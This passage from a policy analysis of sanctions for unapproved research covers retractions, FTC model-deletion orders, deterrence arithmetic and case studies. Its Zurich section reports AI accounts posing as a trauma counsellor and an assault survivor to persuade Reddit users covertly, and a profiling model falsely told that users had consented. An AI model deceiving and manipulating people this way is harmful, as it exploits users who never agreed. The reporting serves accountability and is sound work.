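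These conditions make sense for atrocities, but they would be far too strict for a harmless survey whose author forgot to submit a form. They could also be dangerous in AI research. Suppose a team tests a model without its company's approval and discovers that the model can help an amateur make a toxin. The company needs to know so that it can fix the model, and other developers may need to know too. An overseer could pass the finding to the people who can act on it while forbidding the team to publish it or use it in a product. This would take away most of the team's reward without making anyone less safe.

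### What journals do about missing approval

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors expects authors to seek approval from an independent committee and to show the documents if an editor asks. ICMJE's *Protection of Research Participants* also lets editors judge for themselves whether a study was ethical, even if a committee approved it.

A researcher who forgot to apply for ethics approval usually can't get it afterwards. *Journal/Publisher requesting for ethics approvals*, guidance from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, says the university's ethics committee never approves finished research, because the researcher could no longer make changes the committee wanted. The university warns that publishers will probably reject papers based on unapproved research, and that it treats a fabricated approval as serious misconduct.

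If the missing approval comes to light after publication, the editor must decide whether to retract the paper. According to COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), the purpose of retraction is to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors". But Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* lists unethical research among COPE's grounds for retraction, separately from unreliable findings, so an editor can retract a paper whose results are accurate. Its author will probably still feel punished, and readers may wrongly assume that the data was false unless the retraction notice explains the reason.

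Editors can also publish an expression of concern, a warning attached to a paper, when the evidence is inconclusive or the institution refuses to investigate. Journals have issued 270 expressions of concern and 64 retractions for papers from the Marseille institute, according to *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance*.

Missing approval appears to cause a small share of retractions. *Retracted Publications in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery* examined 53 papers that leading journals in one specialty had published and retracted between 1990 and 2022. Four (7.5%) lacked ethics approval or consent, and 15 involved plagiarism. The sample is too small to represent medicine as a whole. It also can't show how often researchers skip approval, because it is much harder for an editor to discover that an ethics committee never met than to compare two texts for plagiarism.

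Journals can be slow to act even when they know the facts. A German medical authority could not confirm ethics approval for 88 papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt. Almost two years later, *Fate of Articles That Warranted Retraction Due to Ethical Concerns* checked what the journals had done. They had published retraction notices for 79 of the papers, but had clearly and correctly marked the full text of only 48. Just five retractions met all the study's standards. Those standards were strict, but the lack of any notice for the other nine papers is hard to excuse, because a doctor who downloaded one would have had no warning.

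### How model deletion works

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has ordered companies that obtained data unlawfully to delete AI models built with that data. It first issued such an order in 2019, when it told Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, to delete Facebook users' data and any algorithms that came from it.

One such order came from the 2021 case against Everalbum, whose app Ever stored people's photos and used face recognition to group them. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence And Algorithmic Disgorgement* reports the FTC's allegations that the company kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them, and misled users about face recognition. Everalbum settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

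The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to destroy the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. Within 90 days, it had to destroy the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent, and any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. It could keep material that another law or a court required it to preserve, such as evidence for a lawsuit.

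The FTC relied mostly on Everalbum's word that it had made the deletions. The company had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury, and send a full compliance report after a year. For the order's 20-year term, the FTC could demand further reports and records within ten days, interview willing staff and pose as a customer. The order did not require an outside expert to search the company's computers for surviving copies, so an executive who kept one would risk prosecution for perjury only if someone found it.

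In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete data it had allegedly collected unlawfully from children under 13 through its Kurbo app, and any algorithms derived from that data. It also paid a $1.5 million penalty, Akin Gump reported. Margot Kaminski's 2025 review in Jotwell, an online law journal, lists four later cases: Ring and Edmodo in 2023, and Rite Aid and Avast in 2024. Ring, which makes security cameras, had to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, also had to tell other companies that had received its data to delete any models they had trained on it.

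### The legal theory and its critics

The FTC's power comes from a law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from algorithms built with it. Mintz (2024) reports that she based the remedy on the agency's power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law".

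Courts have hardly tested this theory, because the FTC obtained its deletion orders mainly through settlements. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel note that the agency can often get more from a settlement than a judge would grant. In 2021 the Supreme Court stopped the FTC from using one of its main powers to recover companies' past profits. According to Jotwell, the legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend thinks model deletion may survive that ruling because it controls a company's future behaviour rather than taking its money.

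In *Ordering Model Deletion*, Wilf-Townsend (2024) criticises the FTC for applying what he calls a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a company must delete a whole model even if only a little of its training data was unlawful. Suppose a company trains a model on ten million photos and obtained 10,000 of them unlawfully. Those photos make up 0.1% of the data and may have added almost nothing to the model's value, yet the company would have to delete the model. Regulators require this because developers usually can't remove the influence of particular photos from a finished model. Wilf-Townsend argues that deletion would probably be disproportionate in cases such as the New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. He wants courts to consider how much of a model's value came from the unlawful data, how blameworthy the company was, and whether retraining or filtering could solve the problem.

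Christina Lee, another legal scholar, distinguishes two reasons for deleting a model. A regulator may want to take away an unlawful gain, or to remove a dangerous product from use, much as it would recall a faulty car. A recall does not require wrongdoing, and it can start with a warning or a repair. She adds that deletion can hurt innocent businesses that built products on the model.

None of these FTC cases punished a company for skipping an ethics committee, but Lee's distinction would help an overseer who wanted to use deletion that way. If the team testing for biological weapons risks had removed a model's safeguards, the company should destroy that version because it is dangerous, whoever was to blame. The breach did not improve the company's original model, so destroying that too would be excessive. Developers also tend to save copies of a model during training. If a team used unapproved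 data in the final week of training, an overseer could make the company return to the last copy saved before the breach. The company would then lose a week's work instead of a year's.

The FTC has recently become less keen on deletion. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote Commissioner Mark Meador calling deletion one of "the more extreme measures". On the day he spoke, the agency announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion or payment. OkCupid had given almost three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company, in 2014.

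Clarifai deleted the photos anyway, along with the models it had trained on them, and certified the deletion to the FTC in April 2026. But it had held the photos for 12 years. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, and nobody knows whether other models derived from them survive.

### Why deletion often fails for AI

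A model's weights are the numbers set during training. They are stored in ordinary computer files that anyone who has them can copy exactly. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models only to researchers it had approved. About a week later, someone posted them publicly online. If a court had then ordered Meta to delete LLaMA, Meta could have erased its own files, but people who had downloaded the weights would still have had copies.

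A copied model works just as well after a regulator orders it deleted, and someone who wants to use it for fraud won't care about the order. Journals have a similar problem with retracted papers, since they can't make readers forget the findings, but a retraction at least warns readers not to rely on them.

Deleting a model also does not delete the knowledge of how to build it. Engineers who trained a model without approval will remember which methods worked and which didn't, so they can build a replacement more cheaply. Suppose the first model cost $10 million to train and the cost of matching it halves every year. After three years, a replacement would cost $1.25 million, even before any savings from what the engineers had learned. If they had published the method, competitors could build one too.

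A second model can also learn from the first one's answers, a technique called distillation. In March 2023 a team at Stanford University spent less than $500 to generate 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model, then used them to train a version of LLaMA. If OpenAI had later deleted its model, Stanford's would have kept working. An order worded like Everalbum's might cover a company's own second model, but it would not bind an unrelated party that had collected the answers independently.

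Regulators can instead put pressure on businesses that use a tainted model. Data Protection Report's *The EDPB Opinion on training AI models using personal data* (2025) describes advice from the EU's data protection board on models that still contain personal data. Under that advice, a company that deploys another developer's model should check whether it was built lawfully, particularly if a regulator or court has already found that it was not. A business that ignores such a finding may itself be at fault. This could reduce demand for tainted models, but it would have little effect on anonymous users.

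Regulators do better if they act before training finishes. In May 2026 Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had broken privacy law in collecting data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, according to Mondaq's *Canadian Privacy Regulators Publish Findings And Guidance On OpenAI Privacy Compliance*. The investigation took three years, and in that time OpenAI released much more capable models. Ireland's regulator acted much faster that autumn, after X's AI agent, Grok Bot, began collecting personal data for training in late October. X stopped using the data when the regulator asked, UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data* reports.

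## How certain and how heavy penalties need to be

Fines, retractions and deletion orders only hurt researchers who get caught. A company deciding whether to skip an approval may therefore care as much about its chance of getting caught as about the size of the penalty.

### Becker's model of deterrence

The standard way to weigh the two comes from the American economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment* (1974) reprints a paper from 1968. He treated breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice, which people make if they expect to do better from it than from using their time and money in other ways. In the simplest version, the rule-breaker cares only about money, and a penalty deters him if:

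*p* × *F* ≥ *G*

- *G* is the gain, the extra money he makes by breaking the rule instead of following it.
- *p* is the probability that an overseer catches him and imposes the penalty.
- *F* is the penalty in money. Becker converts other punishments into money too. The cost of a prison term, for example, is the offender's lost earnings plus the value he puts on his lost freedom.

Multiplying *p* by *F* gives the expected cost, which is what the offender would pay on average if he broke the rule many times.

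Suppose a developer needs approval to train a model and would earn $50 million more by starting early without it. If the chance of getting caught is 5%, the penalty must be at least $1 billion to offset the gain ($50 million ÷ 0.05). A fine of $1 million, the most California can seek for one violation of its AI law, has an expected cost of $50,000, a thousandth of the gain. If overseers raised the chance of detection to 50%, a penalty of $100 million would be enough.

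An overseer who can also take away the gain, perhaps by ordering the company to delete the model, needs a smaller fine.

| Chance of getting caught | Fine needed if the developer keeps the $50 million | Fine needed if it loses the $50 million when caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 billion | $4.95 billion |
| 5% | $1 billion | $950 million |
| 25% | $200 million | $150 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $50 million |

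Taking away the gain halves the necessary fine when detection is likely, but makes almost no difference when it is rare.

Becker concluded from this arithmetic that if offenders care only about the average result, a government can save money by catching very few of them and fining those few enormous amounts. Catching people is expensive, whereas a fine costs society almost nothing because it only moves money from one party to another. The savings might appeal to an agency like OHRP, which has about ten staff, but they depend on offenders being able to pay any fine, judging their risks correctly and caring only about money.

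### What the simple model leaves out

Some companies can't pay large fines. If a start-up gains $50 million by starting early, and everything it owns, including that gain, is worth $100 million, then a $1 billion fine costs its owners no more than a $100 million fine would. With a 5% chance of detection, their expected cost is $5 million, a tenth of the gain, and raising the fine would not change this. An overseer would have to catch more offenders or find a penalty that doesn't depend on the company's wealth, such as a ban on its managers.

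Delay may be the heaviest penalty for a developer racing to be first. Suppose each month's lead over competitors is worth $10 million, and skipping approval saves the developer five months. With a 50% chance of detection, a ten-month pause would cancel out the expected gain. With a 5% chance, the pause would have to last 100 months, or more than eight years. The threat of delay can work on a company that has no cash to pay a fine, but it can't make up for poor detection.

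*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) used game theory to model a race in which participants could sanction a developer that ignored safety by slowing it down. These sanctions generally reduced unsafe behaviour, even when they were not very efficient. But highly efficient sanctions could suppress useful innovation, because moving fast benefits everyone when the risk of disaster is low.

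*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) explored a milder rule that punishes only developers who break a promise to be safe. A developer can avoid the punishment by promising nothing, but some of its competitors will then stop taking precautions as well. An earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), assumed that careful developers might start cutting corners once they saw others getting ahead that way. If so, one unpunished breach could lead to several more. Both models are idealised and not based on observations of real companies, so they are more useful for showing how a penalty might backfire than for predicting how large it should be.

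People also act on the risk they believe they face, which may differ from the real one. Tyler (2024) writes in *Perceptual Deterrence* that estimates of risk often, but not always, affect whether people break rules. If a developer's managers think they have a 1% chance of getting caught when the real figure is 50%, they will behave as if it were 1%. An overseer who catches many offenders but tells nobody will deter few others.

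Delaying a fine makes it cheaper too. If a company can earn 10% a year on its money, a $100 million fine paid five years from now costs it only about $62 million today. The delayed fine would have to be about $161 million to have the same effect as $100 million paid immediately. Long delays are common. Misconduct inquiries in South Korea that should take months are taking years, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct cases remain unresolved for years in South Korea, data show* (2026). The country's main research funder has overseen 83 cases since 2021, and 49 of them ran late.

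### Reputation and careers

Many researchers who receive an official penalty may also lose collaborators, job offers and the respect of their colleagues. In *The ‘shades of grey’ in research integrity*, 1,573 researchers rated the seriousness of various bad practices and put research without ethical approval among the three worst. A public finding against a researcher could therefore do them a great deal of harm even without a fine.

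The *F* in Becker's formula can include these costs. If a public finding would cost the developer $200 million in lost customers and staff, a 25% chance of detection would deter it without a fine. With a 5% chance, the expected loss would be only $10 million.

The effect of a sanction varies widely from person to person, however. *Crime and punishment in scientific research* (2008) points out that a one-year funding ban does nothing to someone who has retired or is about to take a sabbatical. Medical Brief reported that Kyle Galbraith, a research integrity officer at the University of Illinois, identified 284 people whom the Office of Research Integrity had sanctioned for misconduct between 1992 and 2016. Nearly half of those he studied published again, according to The Scientist's *US Researchers Found Guilty of Misconduct Collectively Awarded $101 Million*. Only 8% later received NIH funding,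 but 17 people in this group won $101 million between them. A finding of misconduct seems to end some careers and barely interrupt others, so an overseer can't rely on damage to reputation as a substitute for a penalty.

### Certainty against severity

In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence on ordinary crime and concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

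Much of Nagin's evidence comes from cases where sentences suddenly became harsher. In California, offenders with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar offenders with only one such conviction, but Nagin reports that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented. Longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Young people in Florida hardly changed their behaviour at 18, when they became liable to much harsher adult punishments.

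Better enforcement produced clearer results. In one randomised experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols in the worst parts of a city, and calls about crime there fell by 6% to 13%. In another, people who owed fines were much more likely to pay when they faced a short but almost certain jail term if they didn't. That result also shows that certain detection must be backed by a penalty, because a researcher who was sure of being caught but also sure of going unpunished would not be deterred.

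Becker and Nagin explain the importance of certainty differently. In Becker's model, doubling the probability of punishment has the same effect on expected punishment as doubling its severity, so offenders who respond more to probability must enjoy taking risks. Nagin suggests that an arrest brings shame and lost opportunities whatever the sentence. His explanation seems more likely for scientists, who can lose their colleagues' trust as soon as a breach becomes public.

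Even so, studies of street crime may be a poor guide to rule-breaking in research. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud changed much less. Visible police officers do little to prevent crimes committed on paper, and skipping an approval is more like fraud than robbery. An overseer would need to make detection more likely by other means, such as checking records.

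*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies of corporate crime and found that punitive sanctions alone had no significant deterrent effect. This gives little support to the idea that large fines work better on companies than on burglars because companies weigh consequences more carefully. Regulatory policies such as inspections deterred companies, though not consistently across all types of study. Combinations of measures had the most consistent effect, on both companies and individuals. The studies define corporate crime in very different ways, so large fines may have worked well in some cases despite the average result.

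Compliance officers, who enforce rules inside companies, have reached a similar view. In interviews reported in *There Is No Quick Fix*, 18 of them discussed sanctions such as formal warnings and dismissal. None considered punishment a suitable first step, but all 18 wanted it available.

There is little direct evidence on scientists. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 6,813 researchers in the Netherlands, using a method that hid individual answers to encourage honesty. About 4% admitted to fabricating results in the previous three years, and a similar share admitted to falsifying them. Researchers who thought reviewers were more likely to detect bad practices reported less misconduct, with 38% lower odds for each standard deviation increase in the perceived likelihood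 of detection.

This fits the view that certainty deters but doesn't prove it, since honest researchers may have more faith in reviewers. At the institutions supporting the survey, only about a fifth of those invited took part, and the survey covered faked results, not missing approvals. Fanelli, Costas and Larivière (2015), in *Misconduct Policies, Academic Culture and Career Stage*, avoided self-reporting by studying retractions and corrections. They concluded that policies on misconduct affect integrity. But a retraction requires someone to notice the problem, so their data can't be used to measure undetected misconduct.

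The evidence therefore favours spending money on detection before raising maximum penalties, at least where detection is as rare as it is for unapproved research. It does not justify trivial penalties, because a $1 million fine will not deter a company that stands to gain $50 million, even if the company is certain to be caught.

### Starting with persuasion

Regulators also have to decide which penalty to use first. *Responsive regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes that they start with persuasion and escalate if it fails. It presents the options as a pyramid, with the mild measures that regulators use most often at the bottom and the harshest at the top. In the version in *Smart regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2017), a regulator moves from persuasion to a warning letter, an administrative notice, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, and finally the suspension and loss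 of a licence.

Suppose a company runs an AI experiment without the approval it needs because an engineer misread the rules. The regulator explains the rules and asks the company to apply. If the company does so, the matter ends there. If it carries on without approval, the regulator sends a formal warning, then seeks a fine, and eventually stops the work. In *Responsive regulation*, an online summary of this approach, Braithwaite writes that firms cooperate at the bottom of this pyramid of responses because they can see that the regulator is able to escalate.

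After a near meltdown at a power plant, the American nuclear industry set up its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. According to Gunningham and Sinclair, the institute relied on education, peer pressure and increasingly threatening letters. Some plants still did not respond, and after five years of frustration the institute turned to the government's regulator. The institute could handle most problems itself, but the worst offenders took it seriously only because the regulator could shut them down.

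Critics have found several weaknesses in this approach. Braithwaite (2005) himself acknowledges, in *Responsive regulation and developing economies*, that the "big stick" at the top of the pyramid is expensive, and a poor or understaffed regulator may not have one. A company that knows this can ignore the early warnings. The pyramid also covers how to treat a breach the regulator already knows about, but not how to find one. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, give detection more attention, and describe a government department whose rigid use of staff left it less able to adjust its inspections. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* considers another possible drawback, the effect of enforcement on citizens' moral support for the law.

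Gunningham and Sinclair reject gradual escalation where there is a serious risk of imminent irreversible or catastrophic damage. They also think a regulator may need to start with tougher measures if it has only one chance to influence a firm, for example because it rarely inspects small employers. Both conditions could apply to AI research. If a team is about to release the weights of a model that can help people make biological weapons, starting with a letter would be too slow. And an overseer that inspects fewer than 1% of institutions a year may not visit the same one again.

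In such cases, the regulator should stop the work before choosing a penalty, which might be only a warning for an honest mistake. It should also be able to penalise a company for starting without approval even if nothing goes wrong, because a fine imposed after a catastrophe can't reverse it and the company may be unable to pay.

### Lower penalties for those who confess

An overseer can find more breaches without hiring more inspectors by giving offenders a reason to report themselves. The US Justice Department has done this with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. Under a leniency policy that it expanded in 1993, the first member to confess and cooperate can escape all criminal fines, and its cooperating employees can avoid prosecution, while the other members face the full penalty.

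Applications to the department rose from about one a year before 1993 to more than one a month afterwards. In the best-known case, the French company Rhône-Poulenc confessed to its part in a worldwide vitamin cartel and paid no criminal fine. In 1999 two other members, Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF, agreed to pay $500 million and $225 million. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, the economist Nathan Miller (2009) found that cartel discoveries rose around the time of the change and later fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if the policy first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. But nobody can count the cartels that remain secret, so the later fall could have other causes.

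Becker's formula can be used to work out when a company will confess. Suppose our developer has already started early and would face a $100 million penalty. If its chance of getting caught is 5%, staying silent costs it $5 million on average, so it would refuse even a 90% discount for confessing, because it would then pay $10 million for certain. If the chance is 60%, silence costs $60 million on average, and a 50% discount becomes attractive because the developer would pay only $50 million. Leniency can therefore add to good detection but can't replace it.

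Too large a discount for confessing can make it profitable to break the rules and then confess. If the penalty after a confession were only $40 million, the developer could plan to start early, confess and keep $10 million of its $50 million gain. An overseer can prevent this by making the developer give up the whole $50 million and waiving only the part of the penalty above that amount.

Cartels are unusually well suited to leniency because each member fears that another will confess first. A company that runs an unapproved experiment on its own has no partner who might confess. It may still fear that an employee will report it, so protecting whistleblowers could make companies more willing to report themselves.

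### The 2026 debate on harsher sanctions

Academics argued for much of 2026 about whether penalties for researchers were too light. Jack Grove described the dispute in *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Times Higher Education, June 2026). The dispute intensified after arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, introduced an immediate one-year ban for authors whose submissions contained references invented by AI.

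Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College in Massachusetts, compared citing an invented reference to driving 3mph over the speed limit, which deserves a ticket, not "the death penalty". He said mistakes slip in because papers often have many authors who pass drafts back and forth. Stephen Vainker, a teacher and independent researcher, thought a one-year ban "should be an absolute minimum" because such references show that the authors haven't read what they cite. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, wanted retractions as well, even for unintentional errors. He asked why anyone should trust authors to check their data if they don't check their references.

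Some governments have already become stricter. India's main research funder will soon make applicants declare any retractions from the past five years, and institutions with many retractions will lose marks in the country's university rankings. Achal Agrawal, who lobbied for the funder's change, admitted that such penalties may sometimes be unfair, but he considers them necessary as long as universities reward researchers for how many papers they publish.

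China has gone further. In August 2026 its main science foundation published details of 31 misconduct cases involving more than 40 researchers, according to PTI's *China Sacks 4 Top Professors, Launches Sweeping Crackdown Against Academic Misconduct* (2026). Four prominent academics lost their posts. The foundation ordered them to return more than 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) in grants and barred them from applying for new ones for three to seven years. The cases against them began when a blogger publicly questioned their research in April. Other researchers may now fear being exposed by bloggers as much as they fear the foundation's bans.

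Some people want to send offenders to prison. *Criminalization of scientific misconduct* describes an argument by Barbara Redman and Arthur Caplan that a junior researcher who fails to publish in good journals may lose her career anyway. If the worst penalty for fraud is also the loss of her career, she has little to lose by cheating. Said (2024), in *The case for criminalizing scientific misconduct*, sees no reason why scientific fraudsters should respond to the threat of prison differently from other fraudsters. That may be true, but research on ordinary crime suggests that longer sentences might not deter other fraudsters much.

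Opponents worry that heavy penalties encourage people to hide their mistakes. Sholto David, who exposes altered images in scientific papers, told Grove that penalising universities in rankings could discourage them from retracting bad research. STAT (2017) reported a related concern that criminal sanctions would lead fraudsters to fight harder through lawyers and make colleagues reluctant to report them. STAT replied that investigators were catching few people anyway.

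Under Becker's formula, doubling a penalty weakens deterrence if it also cuts the chance of detection by more than half. Suppose the penalty for starting without approval is $100 million and the chance of detection is 50%, which gives an expected cost of $50 million. If the government doubles the penalty to $200 million, companies might respond by keeping fewer records and restricting who knows about each experiment. If the chance of detection then falls to 20%, the expected cost drops to $40 million, and the harsher penalty deters less than the old one.

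Nobody has measured how strongly researchers react in this way, and the Times Higher Education debate was mostly about faked or careless papers. A missing approval may be easier to hide, because outsiders can check a reference or an image in a published paper but can't see an experiment a company keeps private. Miller's comparison with a speeding ticket suits a researcher who misreads an exemption and reports it the next day. If she faced the same ban as someone who had lied to an ethics committee, she would have little reason to come forward.

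## AI studies that broke or bypassed approval rules, and what followed

Between 2014 and 2026, four studies became notorious for including people without their consent. The two most recent involved AI models. The older two, a Facebook experiment and a study of the Linux operating system, did not test AI but raised the same questions about who must approve online research.

### Facebook's experiment on emotions

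In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week. It hid some cheerful posts from one group and some gloomy posts from another, then measured the mood of their own posts. People who saw fewer cheerful posts used fewer positive words, a drop of about one word in a thousand. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics published the results in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in June 2014.

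No university ethics committee reviewed the experiment before it ran. The committee at Cornell University, where co-author Jeffrey Hancock worked, decided that he had not done research on people, because he had seen only the results and no individual user's data. The authors argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. Forbes reported that the policy did not mention research until May 2012, four months after the experiment.

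The public learned of the experiment from the paper. Academics and journalists objected, and an American privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission. On 3 July 2014 the journal published an expression of concern. Its editor wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule, but that the company's methods might not have fully respected informed consent and the right to opt out. The journal did not retract the paper, and no regulator appears to have penalised Facebook for the experiment. The company later admitted it had handled the study in the wrong way, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. In October 2014 Facebook announced an internal panel to review sensitive research.

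Like the start-up with the chatbot companion, Facebook had not done unapproved research. But the case showed that research can avoid university review if a company runs the experiment and an academic joins only to interpret the results.

### The University of Minnesota's Linux patches

In August 2020 Kangjie Lu, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, and his doctoral student Qiushi Wu tested whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux, which runs much of the internet. They used false names to email a few small code changes to the engineers who maintain it. The changes appeared to fix bugs but would have created new ones. The researchers said they warned the maintainers in time to keep the flawed code out of Linux.

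Lu and Wu did not consult their university's review board before the study, because they did not think they were studying people. Lu publicised a summary of the paper in November 2020, and some readers urged the pair to talk to the board. The board then decided that the work was not research on human subjects, about three months or more after the emails had gone out. Lu and Wu had argued that they were studying how Linux accepts patches, not the people who review them. That is a generous reading, since they could study the process only by deceiving those people and watching how they replied.

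For several months the researchers faced little more than criticism. Then, in April 2021, another student in Lu's group sent patches that the maintainers considered worthless. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior Linux developers, suspected a second experiment. He told colleagues to reject all contributions from the university and began removing earlier ones. The university's computer science department suspended the research within about a day. The Linux Foundation, which supports the project, demanded that the researchers withdraw the paper. They did so on 26 April, before they were due to present it at a major security conference.

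The researchers said the April patches were unrelated to the earlier study. Linux developers spent the next two weeks checking 435 past contributions from the university and found that the large majority were sound, but 39 still needed fixing. Those 39 don't prove sabotage, because honest programmers also make mistakes. The developers' advisory board then asked the university to have experienced programmers check its patches before sending them.

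### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

People on the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. A team linked to the University of Zurich used the forum to test how persuasive AI can be. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the team's AI accounts posted 1,783 comments. According to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025, and the researchers found the AI three to six times as persuasive as people.

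Some of the accounts used invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers used a second AI model to guess users' age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, so that replies could be tailored to them. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers told this model in its instructions that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. The users had given no such consent, which an auditor could have quickly discovered by checking the instructions against the consent records.

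In April 2024 the faculty's ethics committee considered the team's project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that one of the project's four studies involved chatbots in online forums. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The university told 404 Media that such advice is not legally binding.

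The researchers did not tell the users and knowingly broke the forum's ban on AI comments. They said the question was important enough to justify this, and that they had checked every comment by hand to make sure it was harmless. The forum's moderators also complained that the committee had considered arguments based on people's values, and that the team then switched to arguments tailored to each user's profile without going back to the committee. If so, the team went beyond what the committee had reviewed, in addition to ignoring its advice.

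### How the Zurich case came to light

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment once it was over. The moderators complained to the university, then published a long account of the experiment on 26 April 2025. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that the company had identified most of the accounts involved before the disclosure. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* asks why, if so, Reddit waited for the moderators to complain before banning those accounts. Reddit may have noticed fake accounts without realising that they belonged to an experiment, since its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company did not know about the study until afterwards.

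The university had already reached a first decision when the moderators went public. In its reply to them, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the university said that the ethics committee had looked into the matter and the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The committee refused to block publication, saying it had no power to do so. It also thought suppressing the study would be disproportionate, because the project had produced important insights at minimal risk.

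That position lasted only a few days. On Monday 28 April, Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said that Reddit had banned all the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the team. The university then announced a detailed investigation, and the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Lee did not say what Reddit would demand, and neither side appears to have announced how the dispute ended.

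The researchers gave up a journal article, but their findings remained available. They had already posted a draft online, and when they took it down, Retraction Watch linked to a copy it had saved. They also avoided much of the damage to their reputations because the university and the moderators withheld their names. The researchers said they feared reprisals. Anonymity may well have protected them from abuse, but it also meant that a future employer might never connect them with the study.

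### What the University of Zurich could and did do

The university confirmed the formal warning, Retraction Watch reported in a follow-up. But it also told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that none of its researchers or students were working on the project while it ran. It said responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the university must have warned either a lead researcher who no longer worked there or someone else who had apparently taken no part in the experiment itself.

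The same uncertainty delayed the data protection authorities. Dominika Blonski, the data protection commissioner for the canton of Zurich, told Swissinfo that she first had to establish whether the university or individuals had carried out the research. She was concerned about possible violations, particularly the profiling of users, but had not opened a formal inquiry. As of early December 2026, neither the commissioner nor the university appears to have published findings.

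The ethics committee promised a stricter process, including coordination with online communities before experiments on them. Its current guide for applicants, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (September 2025), contains no rule about consulting online communities, though the committee may be doing this case by case. The guide requires researchers who deceive people to tell them immediately after collecting the data, and researchers who collect data covertly must also get written consent afterwards. The committee refuses to register a study that has already begun, so a team in Lu and Wu's position could not get a decision from it after the fact.

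The guide may also allow the same problem to arise in another way. It encourages researchers to submit several studies in one group application, which can last up to four years. They need to apply again only if a change turns a "no" on the committee's checklist into a "yes", and they must check this themselves. A team that began tailoring its arguments to users' personal details could decide, rightly or wrongly, that none of its answers had changed. The guide also has no rule for a researcher who takes a registered project elsewhere.

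Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, told Horizons that researchers may sometimes study people without their consent if no other method can answer the question and the knowledge is worth it, but that they must tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required permission from the moderators, whom she compared to school administrators. Hurst admitted that she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist, which she thought probably took the study out of the low-risk category. Even a strict committee could therefore have approved the plan without anticipating the worst comments, so someone would also have needed to check what the accounts posted.

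The experiment could have taken other forms. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they often help researchers who approach them first. They also noted that OpenAI had measured its models' persuasiveness with a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its users. Researchers can't use this method to learn whether an AI would change a real user's mind in a live argument, which the Zurich team wanted to know. But OpenAI's use of it weakens the claim that useful research on the subject required secrecy.

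### The UK AI Security Institute's test

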